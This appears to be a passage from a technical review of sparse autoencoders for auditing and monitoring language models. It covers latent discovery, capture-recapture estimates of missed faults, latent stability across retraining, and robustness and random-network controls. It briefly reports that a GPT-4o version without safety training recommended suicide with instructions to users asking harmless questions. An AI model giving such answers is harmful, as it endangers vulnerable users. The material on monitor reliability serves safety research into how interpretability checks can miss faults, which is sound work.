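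The best evidence they cite is a study by Movva and colleagues, which shares an author with their own paper. Movva and colleagues looked for concepts that predict outcomes such as how many readers a headline attracts. Selecting SAE latents produced more statistically significant hypotheses than selecting coordinates of the original text representation, and human raters found the hypotheses from latents more helpful. This is close to a comparison between latents and neurons on a discovery task.

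The GPT-4o study also supports the argument, because Wang and colleagues knew the behaviour but not the concept behind it, and the SAE quickly gave them candidates to test. They say they made faster progress with it than with simpler methods, but they did not measure this. They also report that, once the behaviour was known, Soligo and colleagues subtracted average activations to find a direction that controls it, without using an SAE.

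In the image audits, DORA found character detectors among ordinary neurons, and Vitry and colleagues found background concepts with matrix factorisation. Finding unexpected concepts therefore requires a list of candidates and a way to rank them, but the list doesn't have to come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE should help most when no single neuron represents the concept.

Ordinary testing also reveals unknown problems. When Wang and colleagues graded answers from a version of GPT-4o without safety training, they found that it sometimes recommended suicide, with instructions, to users who had asked harmless questions about their lives.

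Peng and colleagues add that unreliable latents do less harm in discovery than in detection, because researchers can check each hypothesis against the data. If a latent leads them to suspect that headlines about protests attract readers, they can label the headlines and count. This protects against false discoveries but not against omissions, because there is no hypothesis to check if the SAE has no latent for a concept or the latent's description is misleading. Such omissions are the main risk for someone who has to certify that a model is safe, while someone looking for interesting patterns only loses an opportunity.

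### Estimating what an audit missed

An auditor can't count the faults they missed. Planting some faults in the model beforehand gives a detection rate, but only for the kinds of faults somebody thought to plant.

Another approach estimates how many undesirable concepts remain undiscovered, using a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose two independent audits find 12 and 10 undesirable concepts, with 6 in common. The second audit found half of the first audit's concepts, so one can guess that it found half of all the undesirable concepts in the model. The estimated total is 12 × 10/6 = 20. Together the audits found 16, which leaves about 4 that both missed.

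The estimate is reliable only if the audits are independent. If both use the same SAE, both will miss concepts that have no latent and easily find those that have a clear one. The overlap might then be 9 instead of 6, which would lower the estimated total to about 13. The two audits would already have found 13 distinct concepts between them, so the auditors would wrongly conclude that almost nothing was left.

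## Whether the same directions appear again after retraining

Auditors can make two audits more independent by training a second SAE from different random starting values, but the two SAEs may learn different directions. If only one SAE has a latent for a concept, the auditors can't tell whether the network represents that concept or the latent is a by-product of one training run. Theory guarantees the same directions every time only under conditions that real SAEs don't meet, so researchers have to measure how often latents reappear.

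### Matching latents between two runs

The order of an SAE's latents is arbitrary, so latent 57 in one run has no special relation to latent 57 in another. To find counterparts, researchers compute the cosine similarity between every direction in one SAE and every direction in the other. Suppose SAEs A and B have three latents each:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A1 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
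| A2 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| A3 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Here it pairs A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3, for a total of 2.15. With a similarity threshold of 0.7, A1 and A2 count as shared and A3 does not. A looser rule compares each latent with its nearest neighbour in the other SAE. Under that rule, A3 also counts as shared because it is close to B1. On real SAEs, the two rules give almost the same results.

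Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on an MLP layer of the small language model Pythia 160M. Both SAEs received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only their random starting values differed. A latent counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions were both matched to the same latent in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this criterion, 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

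The overlap is far greater than chance, since the nearest of 32,768 random directions in a 768-dimensional layer typically has a cosine of only about 0.15. But the overlap is also far from complete, and training more SAEs increases it only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight.

Some of these "orphan" latents have convincing labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model could predict quite accurately from that description which passages activate it (a score of 0.87 out of 1). The algorithm paired it with a latent in the second SAE that had a cosine similarity of 0.10 to it and responded to characters inside longer words, often in other languages. Paulo and Belrose chose this example for its good label, and latents found in more runs had better labels on average. Still,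 someone using the first SAE to report anomalies could confidently name a concept that had no matching latent in the second.

### Which latents reappear

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 top-k SAEs with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a latent whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of them. About 52% of the latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The overlap is larger than Paulo and Belrose found, partly because this test ignores the encoder directions and the SAEs are smaller.

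Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. They also tended to respond to surface features of the text. Automatic labels mentioned a substring for 39% of unstable latents but only 11% of stable ones. GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable from their labels alone with 88% accuracy, so an analyst with only one SAE can roughly judge a latent's reliability by reading its label.

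Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable latents had little effect on the SAE's reconstructions or GPT-2's predictions, even though they removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to make up for the unstable latents' lower activity. This is less reassuring for anomaly detection than for describing a layer in general, because a latent that is active on one token in 100,000 barely affects an average over all tokens, even if it is the only latent that responds to the anomaly.

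Common concepts reappear more reliably. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs of different sizes on two text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the latents in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. Between SAEs trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of latents matched, compared with mostly 0%, and never more than 15%, of principal components. PCA has no random starting values, so repeating it on the same data gives the same components, but those components depend heavily on the data.

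An SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding repeatable latents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on smaller samples of activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million activations, but only 2% of the latents had a strict match in the reference. At 50 million, 29% did. Automatic scores for the latents' labels didn't rise consistently with more data, so they wouldn't have revealed this difference either.

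### The same space with different latents

A common reply is that the space spanned by the latents is stable across retraining even when individual latents are not. Suresh and colleagues use this argument to defend their energy score, which sums over many latents and doesn't depend on any particular one.

Taken literally, the reply is almost uninformative. An SAE usually has many more latents than the layer has neurons, so its directions span the whole activation space, but the same number of random directions would too. The reply is informative only if it is about a group of latents that spans a smaller subspace.

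Suppose certain inputs produce activations that fill a four-dimensional subspace. SAE A describes it with four latents along the axes. SAE B uses these directions instead:

(½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½), (½, −½, −½, ½).

Every cosine between a direction in A and one in B is 0.5 or −0.5, so no latent has a match at the 0.7 threshold, although both sets span exactly the same subspace. The activation (3, 1, 0, 0) then has the code (3, 1, 0, 0) in A and (2, 2, 1, 1) in B:

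| Quantity | SAE A | SAE B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Length of the activation within the subspace | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| Number of active latents | 2 | 4 |
| Sum of the latents | 4 | 6 |
| Error if only the two largest latents remain | 0 | 1.41 |

Gerasimov and colleagues offer several kinds of evidence that this happens in real SAEs. The directions of unstable latents filled fewer dimensions, about 59% to 65% of the space, compared with 80% for stable latents. The subspace that best summarised the unstable latents of one run also summarised those of other runs well. In a simulation with 100 known directions, 20 of which shared a single plane, the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

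The evidence is suggestive but limited. In a layer of 768 neurons, 59% to 65% of the space is about 450 to 500 dimensions, so we learn very little about an anomaly by knowing that it lies there. The unstable group is also about a fifth the size of the stable group, and smaller sets of directions tend to fill fewer dimensions anyway. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that shared subspaces may not explain every unstable latent.

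In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, which Suresh and colleagues cite, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) paired latents from different language models by how strongly their activity correlated on the same text. They then tested whether the directions in one model were related to one another in a similar way to their counterparts in the other. For one layer each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, the similarity was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs.

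This is good evidence that matched latents have a similar arrangement in both models, but it doesn't show that unmatched latents span the same space. Shuffling the pairs reduces the score almost to zero without changing the span of either set, so the score must measure something other than the span. Lan and colleagues also kept only 10% to 30% of the pairs in most comparisons, removing those whose top tokens had no keyword in common. The unmatched latents were probably among those they removed.

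### Which anomaly scores survive

Retraining an SAE can't affect the full Mahalanobis distance on neurons, because that score doesn't use the SAE. A distance computed within a subspace, such as one of the class subspaces in PLUS, also stays the same if the new latents span the same subspace. With 16 latents per class, however, spanning the same subspace is a much stricter condition than the one Gerasimov and colleagues tested.

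Totals such as the energy score, the reconstruction error and the number of active latents are less certain to be stable across retraining than Suresh and colleagues' argument suggests. In the example above, all three totals differ between A and B even though the subspace is identical. The differences may average out over many inputs, and a detector compares each total with reference values from the same SAE, so two SAEs could still rank inputs similarly. Retraining the SAE several times and correlating the scores of individual inputs across runs would test this.

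The label of a single latent does not carry over from A to B. If an alarm on (3, 1, 0, 0) lists the strongest latent, A gives the label of its first axis, but B has two latents tied for strongest, and neither has a direction like any in A.

Instability matters less for a monitor that always uses the same SAE. If a latent reliably detects malicious answers in tests on new data, it will keep doing so whether or not another SAE would contain it. But researchers can't conclude from one SAE alone that the latent is a natural unit of the network. They need other evidence, such as the steering experiments with the "toxic persona" latent or a high rate of reappearance after retraining.

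### More repeatable dictionaries

The simplest remedy is to choose a different type of SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several on the same layer of GPT-2:

| Type | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| Top-k | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The directions learned by the L1 sparse autoencoder (SAE) reappear most consistently after retraining, but this version leaves more of the activation unexplained, and the unexplained part could include the anomaly. Longer training made the top-k SAE more stable, but about 8% of its directions still failed to reappear even with 10 billion training tokens.

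Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed duplicates and used the ones that reappeared most often to initialise a new SAE. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one and had more stable latents. This method requires training several SAEs. It also favours common concepts, so someone looking for anomalies should keep the discarded latents and inspect them separately.

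Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, restrict where the decoder directions can point. They group the activations into 32,000 clusters and make each direction a weighted average of the cluster centres, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. With centres at (4, 0) and (0, 2), for example, an SAE could learn (3, 0.5) but not (−1, 0). Because the centres don't include the most extreme activations, a relaxed version adds a correction of limited length.

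To measure stability, Fel and colleagues averaged the cosine similarity of the matched directions over four runs. On the image model DINOv2, the average was 0.54 for a top-k SAE and 0.93 for the relaxed version, while the variance explained was nearly the same (89.5% and 89.3%). They also made collages of four objects and checked whether one latent could detect each object. Accuracy was 0.81 for the top-k SAE and 0.94 for the relaxed version, so the relaxed version's directions seem to be more useful as well as more repeatable.

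The stability gain may be smaller than it appears. In the published pseudocode, each latent starts at one cluster centre. If all runs use the same centres, they start from the same directions, which could explain part of their agreement. The new dictionary also contains some nearly identical directions. The highest cosine between two of its latents is 0.97, compared with 0.73 for the top-k SAE.

The method also has drawbacks for anomaly detection. It requires the extra step of clustering the whole dataset. Each centre averages nearly 8,000 of the more than 250 million image patches, so a rare concept will seldom have its own centre, and the correction gives the SAE only limited freedom to represent it.

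**Solving for each code.** In October 2026, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, proposed replacing the encoder. An ordinary encoder computes the whole code in one step, which is fast but inaccurate when directions overlap. In a simulation with known directions, recomputing the codes of a trained ReLU SAE by optimisation raised their correlation with the true values from 0.83 to 0.98, without changing the dictionary. Choi and colleagues suspect that dictionaries vary between runs partly because training updates them using inaccurate codes. Their method, ConSDL, repeats these steps:

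1. For each activation x, find the non-negative code a that minimises ½‖x − Wa − b‖² + λ‖a‖₁, where W contains the current directions, b is an offset and λ sets the penalty.
2. Keep the latents that are active and recompute their values without the penalty, to undo the shrinkage.
3. Update W and b to reduce the reconstruction error, with an added penalty on latents that are active together and have very similar directions.

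Across four small vision and language models, the average cosine similarity between matched directions was 0.84, which was 17.6% higher than the average of six types of SAE but only 1.9% higher than the best of them. The values of matched latents on the same inputs had a correlation of 0.78, 35.9% above the average and 13.3% above the best. The main improvement is therefore in how consistently the latents respond, which matters more for detection than a small change in their directions.

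The third step shows that an average cosine can mislead, because a dictionary can look more repeatable by learning the same few concepts many times. Without the penalty on similar latents, the average on CLIP was 0.85 instead of 0.78, but 5,564 of the 12,288 latents were duplicates, compared with only one when the penalty was used.

ConSDL takes longer to train because it has to solve an optimisation problem for every activation. Choi and colleagues tested it only on layers with 768 neurons, so it is unclear whether the gains extend to models with billions of parameters. Their simulations support using repeatability as evidence that learned directions are close to the true ones, since agreement between runs and closeness to the true directions had a correlation of 0.90 across methods and settings.

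### Small changes to the input

Even with a fixed SAE, a label is of little use if a trivial change to the input changes the label. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) assumes that editing a few tokens changes a text's meaning only slightly, so a robust SAE should keep the same correspondence between latents and concepts.

This assumption can fail because small edits may greatly affect the network. When Suresh and colleagues put typos in 5% of the words in a set of exam questions, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. If the latents change as well, the SAE may be reflecting a real change in the network's activations. Testing the SAE itself requires comparing the change in the latents with the change in the activations.

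Top-k SAEs can fail this test when two latents are nearly tied for the last of the k places. If their values are 2.00 and 1.99, a tiny change in the activation can switch one off and the other on, which would change an explanation that lists the active latents.

*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (November 2026) adds noise to the SAE codes of ImageNet photographs instead of the photographs themselves. It measures certified accuracy, the share of images for which the method can guarantee the correct class despite the noise. Certified accuracy was 0% with ordinary noise of standard deviation 0.5 and 63.8% with noise that follows the local shape of the data.

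In one example, a photograph of a rose hip kept its predicted class under ordinary noise, but latents for weak or absent concepts became active. This is expected because most latents in a sparse code are zero, and random noise pushes about half of them above zero. Still, the example shows that a correct predicted class is poor evidence that the active latents still describe the image.

### SAEs trained on random networks

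Another control is to train an SAE on a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so any result equally good there can't be evidence of learned concepts.

Labels often fail this test. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, the automated interpretability scores fell almost to chance only when the researchers gave each word a new random vector every time it occurred. This supports the idea that a latent can be easy to describe just because it responds to a single word.

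In the random networks, latents at every layer tended to respond to one or a few tokens, whereas in the trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. A high label score is therefore more convincing when the latent responds to many different words with a common meaning.

Repeatability distinguishes a trained network from a random one more clearly than label scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, leaving most latents unstable, although many still had good label scores. The stable latents of the trained GPT-2 therefore can't be due only to the text, the network's design and the SAE's training procedure, because all of these were the same for the random network.

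Retraining would also identify the partly random SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues, whose labels scored nearly as well as those of normal SAEs. If the decoder directions stay at their random starting values, a second run with new starting values will have entirely different directions. Suppose instead that each direction can turn during training but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value. Even if two directions from different runs turn as far as they can towards the same concept, at right angles to both starting points, the cosine between them will be only about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, well below the threshold.

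The random-network control can't show that a particular latent is correct or that the trained network uses it. If typos raised the energy score just as clearly in the random network, the score would be detecting unusual spelling, not a failure of anything the trained network had learned. The detector could still give useful alarms, but the names of the active latents would not explain why the trained network made a mistake.
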